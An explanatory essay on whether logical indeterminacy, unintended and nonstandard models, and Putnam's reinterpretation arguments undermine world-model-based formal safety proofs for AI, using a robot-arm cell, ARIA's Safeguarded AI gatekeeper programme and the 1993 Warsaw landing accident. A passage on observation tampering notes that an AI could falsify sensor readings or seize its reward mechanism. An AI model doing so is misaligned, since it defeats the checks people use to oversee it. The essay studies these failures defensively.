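# Is logical indeterminacy the real obstacle for AI safety specifications that rely on world models?

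## What is a world-model-based safety specification, and how can it be misread?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas passing a test shows only that the test found no violation. Engineers already use it for processors, aircraft controllers and operating-system kernels. Some researchers want to require developers of advanced AI to prove that an action is safe before a system may take it, or at least to prove an upper bound on the risk. Such a proof manipulates symbols, and it protects people only if those symbols stand for the right things. Logicians have known for about a century that formulas alone cannot determine what their symbols stand for. Might safety proofs fail in practice for this reason, or for more ordinary reasons, such as a wrong model or a broken sensor?

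*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and divided it into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states formally, in the world model's vocabulary, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The approach needs a world model because most harms happen outside the computer. Programmers can prove without one that a chatbot never prints a certain string, but to prove that its advice never injures anybody, they need a description of what people do with the advice and what happens to them as a result.

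In the paper's appendix the three parts become functions. Take a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $O$ of observations. A policy $\pi$ picks the next action from the record of past observations and actions. The world model is a function

$$m: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which returns, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over observations and states. (It returns a set because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities.) The specification is a function $\psi$ that gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. The system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible range.

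None of these functions takes the world itself as an argument. The guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour in the model, so someone must show separately that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps in the model, then we should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in ten thousand per step, a proof covering a thousand steps gives a lower bound of about 90 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues also address the objection that the world may be too complex to model at all. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

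### Levels of model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each option would provide if it were implemented successfully, regardless of how likely that is. The two scales are separate, so the entries in a row of this table are unrelated.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | None |
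| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges assesses safety |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models from science | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural components for some human concepts |
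| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Formulas that AI composes and humans audit part by part |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, at great effort |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

At level 4 of the specification scale, the rule is an ordinary logical formula, but some of its predicates are neural networks trained to represent human concepts. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm, but the concept is still hard to formalise in general, and so is what a person looks like to a camera. Using a network as the predicate means nobody has to write out the definition. However, an auditor can read the formula and still not know which physical states it rules out, because that depends on the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a stand-in for a concept such as harm may track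 human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises against the stand-in. They also warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot single out one reward function (a numerical score for outcomes, and a common form of learned specification).

### The programme since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has run since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. In the original design ARIA described to applicants, a "gatekeeper" built from a formal world model and safety specifications would monitor other AI agents and keep their behaviour safe.

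The plan has since changed considerably. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the job because general frontier models were gaining the necessary abilities faster than he had expected. ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on AI that controls physical equipment and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. By the end of April 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as director, and Dalrymple had stayed on as technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and conceded that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.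 ARIA is now looking for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, through a £20 million call.

World models are still part of the work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theory teams whose task includes producing certificates that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. Ammann still lists robots in human environments as a possible application. She also notes that once machines do most of the proving, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". It therefore matters how a specification can be wrong even when its proof is valid.

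### What a formula leaves open

Take a robot arm in a fenced factory cell. It may move only when no person is in the cell. As a formal specification the rule might read:

*always (Moving implies not Occupied)*

The logical words "always", "implies" and "not" have fixed meanings. "Moving implies not Occupied" is false only when Moving and Occupied both hold. With "always" in front, the sentence is true if the two never hold at the same time.

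Moving and Occupied are predicates, and logic gives them no meaning of their own, so "P" and "Q7" would do just as well. They get their meaning from an *interpretation*, which assigns objects to the names in a sentence and sets or relations to its predicates, making the sentence true or false. The rule for the arm contains no names, so an interpretation only has to assign a set of moments to each predicate. If there are five moments, an interpretation could assign 1, 2 and 5 to Moving and 3 and 4 to Occupied. The two sets share no moment, so the sentence is *true in that interpretation*. If Occupied gets 4 and 5 instead, the sentence is false, because both sets contain moment 5.

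The *intended interpretation* is the one the specification's writers had in mind. Here, Moving covers the moments when any joint of the arm turns, and Occupied covers the moments when any part of a living person is inside the fence. The formula itself doesn't specify these meanings. If Moving meant "the lift is travelling" and Occupied meant "the lift door is open", the same formula would be a sensible rule for lifts. Adding sentences would rule out some interpretations, but never all except one. This is called *logical indeterminacy*, which means that a set of sentences is true under many interpretations, so the sentences alone do not select one. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem is a related, stronger result about theories with infinitely many objects. Many of the unintended interpretations are harmless. Problems can arise only when there are *diverging interpretations*, meaning two that give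 the formula different truth values in some state the system could reach.

### From the word to the cell

Several links connect the word "Occupied" to a technician standing next to the arm. The modeller ties the predicate to *occ*, a variable in the world model's state that takes the value 0 or 1. The controller receives an observation, a signal with the value "empty" or "occupied", and has no access to *occ* itself. The signal comes from a sensor such as a pressure mat on the floor, or from a camera with a trained classifier. The sensor or camera monitors the actual cell, which may or may not have somebody in it.

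A verifier can prove the rule from five claims. The arm starts from rest, and the controller supplies power only while the signal reads "empty". The signal reads "occupied" whenever somebody is in the cell or within one metre of it. The arm stands still within 0.2 seconds of a power cut. Nobody covers that last metre in under 0.5 seconds. So anyone who approaches sets off the signal at least 0.5 seconds before entering, and the arm has stopped by the time they arrive and stays still until they have gone. The arm therefore never moves while *occ* holds in any run of the model. The proof covers every moment at which people might walk in, so the model does not have to predict when they will.

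With the mat and a written definition of Occupied, this is a Level 3 specification. If engineers use a classifier only as a sensor, the model still has its own variable *occ*, plus a claim about how well the classifier tracks it. At Level 4, the classifier becomes part of the specification itself, and Occupied becomes a *learned predicate*, which means that the classifier's output, instead of a written definition, determines when it holds. The formalism then has no separate standard to check that output against.

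### Four faults

The arm can hit somebody even if the proof is flawless. Suppose the modeller took Occupied to mean that someone is standing on the floor of the cell, while the people who wrote the rule meant that any part of a person is anywhere inside the fence. The mat works, and every claim in the model is true as the modeller reads it. Then a technician crawls in along the conveyor belt to free a jammed part, and the arm swings round. The formula is true on the modeller's reading but false on the intended one. The fault is an unintended interpretation, and testing the mat against the modeller's definition won't reveal it.

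*Mis-modelling* is a false claim in the world model about how the world behaves. Suppose everyone agrees on what Occupied means, but a mechanic has fitted a heavier gripper and the arm now needs 0.8 seconds to stop. Someone who walks in briskly reaches the cell after 0.5 seconds and shares it with a moving arm for the remaining 0.3 seconds. Timing the arm with a stopwatch would have revealed the error.

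The operators might also get tired of stoppages and wire a bridge across the mat's contacts, so that the signal reads "empty" all day while people come and go as before. This is *observation tampering*, which means changing what the sensors report without changing the state they are meant to report. It makes a claim in the model false, but the claim was true until someone tampered with the sensor, so an earlier test would not have caught the problem. The AI could also do the tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the worry that a system trained on human feedback might take control of the mechanism that delivers its reward instead of doing what people want.

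If a camera and a Level 4 classifier replace the mat, the classifier can learn the wrong concept. Suppose everybody inside the fence wore an orange vest in the training footage, and the classifier learned to respond to the vests. When a visitor in a grey coat walks in, the output stays at "empty". Nobody has tampered with the camera, the stopping times are right, and the authors and the modeller agree on what Occupied means. Further tests on people in vests would not reveal the error.

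The boundary between these faults depends partly on what one holds fixed, so two descriptions fit the conveyor accident. If Occupied keeps its intended meaning, the accident was due to mis-modelling, since it was false that the signal reads "occupied" whenever somebody is in the cell. If Occupied means what the modeller took it to mean, that claim was true and the formula expressed the wrong rule.

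### Two views

On the *empirical view*, specifications fail because of mis-modelling, faulty sensors or tampering, not because of logic. The people who write "Occupied" know what they mean by it. They connect the word to the cell through sensors, causal links or training, which is called *grounding*, and they can detect and repair a bad connection. A modeller who confuses the floor with the whole cell has made an ordinary mistake about a factory. A team that trains a classifier only on footage of orange vests has made the same kind of mistake and can fix it by collecting better footage.

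On the *relocation view*, grounding moves the indeterminacy into the sensors, the training data or the causal links without removing it. A mat responds to weight and a camera to light, so the same reading can have many causes. A heavy crate can trigger the mat just as a person would, and a vest on a hook can look like a person to the camera. Anyone who calls the mat a detector of people has already chosen among the possible causes. Training data has the same problem, because any finite set of images fits more than one concept. Adding a second sensor or a larger data set may well prevent the next accident, but it also adds something else that somebody has to interpret.

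## Can a verified system fail because its formulas have unintended models?

In logic, a *model* of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes all of them true. A world model written as formulas therefore has models in this sense, usually far more than its authors had in mind. An *unintended model* is one that differs from the intended interpretation. If a safety proof is valid but its formulas have unintended models, could the machine satisfy the proof and still hurt somebody?

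### Models of every size

The best-known results about unintended models are the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems. They apply to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. They depend on Georg Cantor's discovery that infinite sets come in different sizes. A set is *countable* if one could list its members one after another, as with the whole numbers or the fractions. Every list of real numbers leaves some out, so the real numbers are uncountable.

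By the downward theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* puts it, a set of first-order sentences with an infinite model also has a countably infinite one. By the upward theorem, it has models of every infinite size. (Both versions assume a countable vocabulary, which any vocabulary that people can write down will be.)

The axioms of set theory imply that uncountable sets exist, yet by the downward theorem, if those axioms have a model, they have a countable one. Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, explained why this is not a contradiction. A set is uncountable in a model if the model contains no pairing of the set's members with the whole numbers, but such a pairing may still exist outside the model. Thoralf Skolem, who pointed this out in 1922, concluded that even "finite" and "infinite" are relative notions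 within axiomatic set theory.

The consequences are milder for an engineer. Suppose a world model gives the position of a robot's gripper in real numbers and describes its motion with polynomials. The real algebraic numbers are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. They include √2 but not π, and they are countable, yet they satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences about addition, multiplication and order as the full real numbers. A factory whose positions were all given by real algebraic numbers would have no point exactly π metres from the wall, but it would meet exactly the same requirements in this language as an ordinary factory.

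The same holds well beyond this example. Putnam uses a stronger form of the downward theorem, which finds a countable model inside any larger one and keeps each predicate's relation the same among the remaining objects. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, adds that the smaller model can be chosen so that exactly the same first-order sentences are true in both, so no first-order specification can be true in one and false in the other.

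Neither Löwenheim–Skolem theorem applies to a theory that has only finite models. With an identity sign, a single sentence can require that there be three different things and that everything be one of them, so all its models have exactly three objects. Abbott and Hauser (1995) point out in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* that the fixed size may depend on treating "is identical to" as a logical word with a fixed meaning. Digital controllers have finite memory, and many verification tools work on finite sets of states, so the theorems don't apply there.

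Someone with an infinite world model might try to avoid the theorems by rejecting the mathematics behind them. The philosopher Timothy Bays has argued that Putnam's opponents can do something similar. They can reject the set theory that Putnam uses to construct unintended models, or they can accept it and worry only about unintended models of their theory with that set theory added. Button answers that the argument for countable models needs only a very weak theory of arithmetic. It also needs only the premise that if a theory has a model, it has an unintended one, and people who believe their theory already accept that it has a model. Button seems right, so the better question is whether the unintended models do any harm.

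### Shuffling the objects in the cell

A simpler argument also works for finite domains. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates it with three objects named Ajax, Betty and Chad, of which only the first two are cats. If we shuffle the objects but leave all the labels where they are, every true sentence stays true.

Try this with the fenced factory cell at a moment when the arm is moving, a crate is lying beside it, and the technician is standing outside. The shuffle puts the technician in the arm's place, the crate in the technician's place and the arm in the crate's place. Names and predicates now apply to whatever has moved into position:

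| Symbol | Intended interpretation | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| "the arm" | the arm | the technician |
| "the technician" | the technician | the crate |
| "the crate" | the crate | the arm |
| Moving | the arm | the technician |
| Person | the technician | the crate |
| Inside | the arm, the crate | the technician, the arm |

"The arm is Moving" is still true, because "the arm" now names the technician, the only object in the new set for Moving. "The technician is Inside" is still false, because "the technician" now names the crate, which is not in the new set for Inside. The safety rule, "if the arm is Moving, no Person is Inside", is also still true, because the crate is the only object in the new set for Person.

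No choice of sentence would have made a difference. Let $\pi$ be the shuffle, $W$ the intended interpretation and $P$ the shuffled one. For any name $t$ and predicate $R$,

$$t^P \in R^P \iff \pi(t^W) \in \pi(R^W) \iff t^W \in R^W$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Relations work the same way, with pairs or triples of objects moving together. "Not", "and" and "implies" depend only on the truth values of their parts. If an object $a$ used to make "something is Inside" true, then $\pi(a)$ does so now, and since every object takes exactly one other object's place, "all" and "some" come out as before. Button stresses that this takes only elementary reasoning. It doesn't depend on first-order logic either, so a more expressive language wouldn't block it. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, called Putnam's reasoning "clearly right" but added that it was unclear "just what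 it is right about".

The table covers only one moment, but the two interpretations still agree if the technician walks in, provided the shuffle is applied afresh to each state. After the shuffle, the crate is the only Person, and it counts as Inside exactly when the technician is really in the cell. So if the technician enters while the arm is moving, the rule becomes false on both interpretations at the same instant.

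### Cats and cherries

Putnam wanted the two interpretations to agree in every way things could have been, or *possible world*, and not only in the actual one. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he took the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and gave both nouns new meanings that vary from world to world:

| What the world is like | "Cat" now applies to | "Mat" now applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
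| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true on both readings |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true on both readings |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false on both readings |

In the last row, the new reading is false because no cherry is on a quark. In worlds of the first kind, including ours, "cat" applies to cherries on the new reading. Yet the sentence has the same truth value on both readings in every possible world.

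A theorem in the book's appendix extends this to a whole language. If some predicate applies to some things but not everything in at least one world, then there is a second interpretation that disagrees with the original but makes the same sentences true in every possible world. In each world with such a predicate, Putnam shuffles the objects in a way that changes which ones the predicate applies to, then reinterprets every other predicate using the same shuffle. He leaves the remaining worlds unchanged.

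Vann McGee objected that some names should refer to the same object in every possible world. If "Ajax" names Ajax here, it should name him everywhere he exists, and using different shuffles in different worlds would break that link. Using one shuffle everywhere would keep each name attached to a single object, although Button notes that this may be impossible if different worlds contain different things. A world model with a fixed list of objects need not have this problem, because the same shuffle can be used in every state. An engineer therefore can't rely on McGee's objection to rule out the shuffled readings of "arm" and "technician".

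### When a second reading makes a difference

Suppose a machine acts only to keep a set of sentences true, and its designers use those sentences to divide possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. If two interpretations give every sentence the same truth value in every state, they divide the runs in the same way. The verifier then approves the same controller under both, and the machine makes the same movements. Any injury would happen under either interpretation, so choosing between them could not have prevented it.

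This answers the simplest version of the worry, that an AI told to protect cats might protect cherries because both readings are logically possible. Putnam's reinterpretation changes what "protect", "feed" and "injure" apply to as well as what "cat" applies to, so a machine that makes all the reinterpreted sentences about cherries true must do exactly what a machine that looks after cats would do.

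Only diverging interpretations can change what the machine does. They usually arise when one word changes its meaning and the rest do not. Abbott and Hauser doubt that anyone could construct Putnam's kind of example by changing a single word, and this is easy to prove for a cell where every object has a name. Suppose all the names still refer to the same objects but Inside applies to a different set. Some object then belongs to only one of the two sets, so the sentence that calls it Inside changes its truth value.

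Ordinary misreadings change the meaning of some terms but not others. The modeller who took Occupied to mean "someone is on the floor of the cell" did not reinterpret Moving. To be harmless, the reinterpretation would have needed matching changes throughout the vocabulary, which nobody makes by accident.

Diverging interpretations are also very easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument of Putnam's about an ideal theory of an infinite world. If the theory is consistent and requires infinitely many objects, one can build a model of it from the objects in the world, whatever those objects are really like. After an accident, a manufacturer could similarly look for a reading of the safety rule on which the arm never broke it. That reading would not help the injured technician, because all that matters is whether the rule is true as its writers meant it.

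### What the verifier guarantees

*Model checking* verifies a system by evaluating a formula in one given structure. Suppose a state of the robot cell records three facts: whether somebody is in the cell, whether the signal reads "occupied", and whether the arm is moving. This gives eight possible states. The model checker starts a list with the state in which the cell is empty, the signal reads "empty" and the arm is at rest. It adds every state that one step could lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Then it checks whether any state on the list has both a person in the cell and a moving arm.

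The program uses a table to look up which states count as Occupied. Other structures may make the same formula true, but the program doesn't use them, so unintended models don't affect what it does. The table may not match the factory, though, and the program cannot check whether it does.

In the finite case, one first-order sentence can replace the table. For the three objects in the cell, it would read roughly: "There are three different things and nothing else; one is Moving and Inside but not a Person; one is a Person but neither Moving nor Inside; and one is Inside but neither Moving nor a Person." Every model of this sentence has three objects in these three roles, so the sentence fixes the structure *up to isomorphism*, meaning that any two models match object for object and predicate for predicate. The same method works for any finite structure with finitely many predicates, including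 a network of states and the steps between them. The sentence for a large system would be extremely long, but the safety rule would hold in all of its models or in none.

A verifier can also prove the rule from axioms, as in the argument about the pressure mat and the stopping time. Any proof system worth using is *sound*, which means that whatever it proves is true in every model of the axioms. The rule is therefore true in all the unintended models, however many there are. If the axioms are true on the intended interpretation, that interpretation is also a model, so the rule is true there too.

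An unintended model can, however, prevent a proof. Without the claim that nobody covers the last metre in under 0.5 seconds, the remaining claims have a model in which a sprinter crosses the strip in 0.1 seconds and reaches the cell before the arm has stopped. The factory may never have employed such a sprinter, in which case the rule is true on the intended interpretation. The verifier still can't prove the rule, because soundness would require it to be true in the sprinter's model too. The engineers have to add the missing claim about walking speed or widen the strip.

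Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 proves the converse for first-order logic, that a sentence true in every model of the axioms has a proof from them. So a verifier fails to prove a rule, even with unlimited time, only if the axioms have a model in which the rule is false. A system that needs a proof before it may act would then refuse to act. Refusing could be expensive, and in some settings dangerous, but the verifier has not certified anything false.

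If the proof is valid and the rule expresses what was intended, but the arm still hits somebody, then by soundness at least one axiom must be false on the intended interpretation. Perhaps the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop instead of 0.2, or somebody has bridged the mat's contacts. This is the best logical argument for the empirical view, because engineers investigating the accident can look for the false axiom by checking each one, without ever considering unintended models.

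Axioms with no models are a bigger danger for a verifier than axioms with too many. Suppose one modeller writes that the arm always stops within 0.2 seconds of a power cut, another writes that it sometimes takes 0.8 seconds, and both claims end up among the axioms. No interpretation can make both true. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the verifier can prove both that the arm is safe and that it isn't. Finding even one model of the axioms, intended or not, shows that they don't contradict each other.

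### A countdown that never reaches zero

Unintended models cause more trouble when the specification requires something to happen, such as *eventually the arm stops*. Suppose a counter starts at some whole number $k$ and drops by one at every tick of a clock, and the arm stops when the counter reaches zero. The modellers describe both the ticks and the counter with the standard first-order axioms of arithmetic. A verifier can prove from these axioms, by induction, that the counter reaches zero at tick $k$.

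The axioms also have models with numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. To find one, add infinitely many further sentences to the axioms:

$$k > 0,\quad k > 1,\quad k > 2,\quad \dots$$

Any finite selection of these has a model, because one can simply choose a large enough $k$. A proof of a contradiction would have finite length and could use only finitely many of the sentences, so no such proof exists. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the whole set therefore has a model. In that model $k$ exceeds every ordinary whole number, and logicians call it *nonstandard*. (The general principle, that a set of first-order sentences has a model if each of its finite parts does, is called *compactness*.)

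From a nonstandard start, the counter runs through $k, k-1, k-2, \ldots$ After any finite number of ticks, it is still nonstandard and the arm is still moving. Yet "there is a tick at which the arm stops" is true in this model, because the model contains a tick numbered $k$. Infinitely many ticks come before it, so nobody standing by the fence would ever see the arm stop.

The proof is still correct about a real arm, since a real counter starts at an ordinary number. But the axioms can't express that the number is ordinary. If the modellers allow only ordinary ticks but describe the counter only with first-order axioms, there is a model in which the arm never stops. The verifier then can't prove that the arm stops, although every real arm of this design would.

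In practice, adding a deadline solves the problem. If one tick lasts a millisecond, an arm required to stop within 0.2 seconds has 200 ticks to do so. In every model of the arithmetic axioms, the numbers up to 200 are the standard ones, so the arm cannot meet the requirement by stopping at a nonstandard tick. An engineer would want a deadline anyway, because an arm that is only required to stop eventually may stop too late.

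Nonstandard time can also block the proof of a true "always" sentence. Suppose a contrived controller searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic and will start the arm with people inside if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the arm never starts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they have a model in which the search succeeds at a nonstandard tick. A verifier that has only these axioms therefore can't prove that the controller is safe, even though it is safe at every real moment.

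### Reachability and temporal logic

Many safety requirements have the form "no dangerous state is reachable", where *reachable* means that some finite number of steps leads there. First-order logic can express reachability in any particular number of steps. For example, a target is reachable in two steps if some state comes next after the present one and the target comes next after that state. But no first-order formula built from "next" covers all finite numbers of steps at once.

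Compactness explains why. Suppose there were such a formula. Take two states $a$ and $b$, and assert that $b$ is reachable from $a$. Then add that $b$ is not reachable in zero steps, nor in one step, nor in two, and so on for every whole number. Any finite selection of these sentences has a model, namely a long enough chain of states from $a$ to $b$. By compactness, all of them together have a model. In that model $b$ would be reachable in a finite number of steps but not in any particular number, which is impossible. So the formula does not exist. (This proof needs infinite structures, but logicians have shown by other means that no single formula works for all finite ones either. For one given structure with $n$ states, a formula for "in at most $n-1$ steps" is enough.)

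Verifiers have two ways around this. A model checker doesn't need the formula, because it lists the reachable states one round at a time. Someone working from axioms can look for an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, survives every step and rules out danger. For the robot arm, it might be that whenever somebody is inside the cell or within a metre of it, the power has been off for as long as they have been there. Each of the three requirements concerns a single state or a single step, so first-order logic can express them all. Together they guarantee that no ordinary finite sequence of steps leads to danger.

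*Temporal logics* are formal languages with built-in words for time, such as "always" and "eventually". They exclude nonstandard time by definition. In linear temporal logic, a run is a sequence of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "eventually the arm stops" is true of a run if the arm stops at one of those positions. The earlier argument with an infinite list of sentences would now use the sentences that the arm eventually stops, but not at position 0, not at position 1, and so on. Any finite selection of these is true of some run, but no run satisfies them all, so compactness fails and nonstandard time never arises.

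Under this stipulation, once a temporal logic also contains "all" and "some" for objects, no proof system can derive every formula that is true of all runs. Verifiers accept this limit because many practical problems need only a fragment of the language, and because a program can compute whether a formula is true of all runs of a finite-state system.

Second-order logic lets "all" range over sets, so an axiom can require that every set of numbers which contains zero and the successor of each of its members contains all numbers. If "every set" really means every set, this axiom excludes nonstandard numbers. But as Button points out, the completeness theorem also yields models of second-order theories in which "every set" covers only some of the sets. To exclude those models, one must insist on the full reading, which the formulas can't enforce by themselves. The definition of a run in temporal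 logic relies on a similar understanding, because it presupposes that readers already know what 0, 1, 2 "and so on" means.

This supports the relocation view as far as logic goes, since the standard meaning of "finite" comes from the people who use the formalism. But it is hard to see how this could cause an accident. Two engineers who disagreed about nonstandard numbers would still agree about what the arm does in the next 200 milliseconds. Rounding errors in the controller's arithmetic are much more likely to cause trouble.

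### States that nobody has seen

Soundness protects the sentences that a verifier has proved. Axioms usually leave others undecided, and unintended models may disagree about those. Putnam considered whether this matters even in mathematics. Why should mathematicians care that set theory has many models, he asked, if all of them make the same sentences true? His answer was that they don't. One example is the sentence $V = L$, which means that every set can be built by a certain procedure of Gödel's. It is true in some models of the usual axioms and false in others. Putnam also found it hard to believe that human decisions and experience could ever provide a complete set of axioms. (He went on to argue that measurements could not settle the matter either, to which the philosopher David Lewis replied that nature itself makes some interpretations better than others.)

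The undecided sentences in a factory are more ordinary. Suppose the cell's computer describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 possible combinations. After years of work, the log contains 4,000 of them, and a supervisor has marked each of these as occupied or not. Occupied could apply or fail to apply to each of the 1,044,576 unmarked combinations, so the log leaves $2^{1{,}044{,}576}$ candidate meanings for the word. The axioms eliminate many of these, but typically more than one remains.

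A complete description of how states follow one another may not settle which real situation each state represents. In *World shuffling and quantifiers*, Pruss (2018) shows the general pattern by shuffling whole worlds instead of the objects inside them. He reinterprets sentences so that each is true in a world if, on the standard interpretation, it is true in the world that the shuffle assigns to that world. This preserves all logical relations between sentences. If the shuffle leaves the actual world in place, every actually true sentence also remains true, but the sentences now describe some of the other worlds differently.

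We can apply this to two situations that have never occurred in the cell. In one, a technician is lying on the conveyor belt; in the other, the cell is empty and the belt has snapped. If we swap them, Occupied is false of the situation with the technician and true of the one with the empty cell. Unlike the shuffle that put a crate in the technician's place, this swap changes truth values in particular states, so the two interpretations disagree about those states, though they agree on the whole log. Keeping the ordinary meaning of "next" would exclude many such swaps, because they would make the modellers' claims about which states lead to which false. It wouldn't exclude a swap between two situations that lead to and follow from matching states.

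None of this contradicts soundness. In the conveyor accident, the proof was valid, but its axiom about the signal was false on the intended reading once somebody crawled in along the belt. The axiom had been true in every situation recorded before then.

A defender of the empirical view can reply that this is ordinary ignorance about a factory. An engineer can put a dummy on the belt and watch the signal, whereas no experiment would tell us whether $V = L$. She can also ask the people who wrote the rule whether they meant to protect people on the belt, and they will say yes. A defender of the relocation view will grant both points and ask about the next unseen case, perhaps a child asleep inside a crate. Engineers can test that case too, but only after someone has thought of it.

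## Where have formal guarantees failed in practice?

Critics of safety proofs for AI mostly doubt that anyone can make an accurate enough world model, and worry less about the formulas. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made this case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that looks for bugs by running programs on random inputs, and he likes formal methods as one approach among several. He divides a project into four layers: the properties that should always hold, a specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Errors can enter between any two adjacent layers.

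Hatfield-Dodds thinks that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verifiers to handle. He has a separate complaint about the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, he said, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model is accurate. This sounds like the relocation view, but what he thinks has moved is an ordinary question of fact. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. That, he said, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. (A more modest version would have experts approve a list of sequences and prove only that the machine can make nothing else. The proof would then need no biology, but the experts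 would still need it to write the list.)

Existing guarantees are also narrower than they may sound. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the onboard software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The result ruled out certain failures caused by flaws in the program, but it didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer running it. Mathematics also can't establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden additions, so someone has to check that separately.

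Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues replied that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. People who test a system by attacking it, by contrast, assume that nobody will later find an attack they missed, and they rarely have to say so. If the reply is right, an investigator should be able to trace a failure to a stated assumption that was false or to one that was left out.

### Wheels and runways

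The software engineer Michael Jackson worked out what such a list has to contain. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, used a lift as his example. A *requirement* $R$ is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world, such as that the lift comes when somebody presses the button. An *environment assertion* $E$ is a claim about how the world behaves regardless of the computer, for instance that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A *specification* $S$ mentions only what the computer shares with the world, such as the motor switch and the floor sensors. The engineers must show that

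$$E, S \vdash R$$

which means that $R$ follows from $E$ and $S$ without any further knowledge of the environment. (Jackson's $R$ corresponds to the safety specification of Dalrymple and colleagues, and his $E$ to their world model. His $S$ is what the controller has to do.)

Jackson also worried about interpretation. He advised engineers to build their descriptions from a few *ground terms* that people can recognise reliably, and warned that familiar nouns often fail this test. An airline's software might treat "flight" as a basic term, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one, or whether one flight can have two legs on different aircraft. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout, adopts Jackson and Pamela Zave's word *designation* for an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Under this approach, engineers write down the intended interpretation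 so that other people can check it.

Lecturers often illustrate the scheme with an aircraft that crashed in Warsaw in 1993. The version in Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, goes as follows:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: reverse thrust is available if and only if the computer receives pulses from the wheel sensor.
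- First assumption: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- Second assumption: the sensor sends pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.

The requirement follows from the other three lines. But on a flooded runway, a tyre can slide over the water without turning, which makes the first assumption false. The aircraft is then moving on the runway without reverse thrust.

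Easterbrook (2004) uses almost the same example, but his requirement is that reverse thrust be available *only* when the aircraft is moving on the runway. If the wheels slide and the computer withholds reverse thrust, Atlee's requirement is false but Easterbrook's is still true. His rule protects against reverse thrust in the air but doesn't require it to be available when the pilot needs to stop, so the rule would have held all the way to the end of the runway.

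On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in heavy rain with a tailwind, about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed for its weight. Its right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left ones followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The engines' thrust reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers of both main legs were under load. The ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift, needed either the same condition or wheels on both legs turning at more than 72 knots. The crew therefore had neither reversers nor spoilers for those nine seconds. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on, and two people died.

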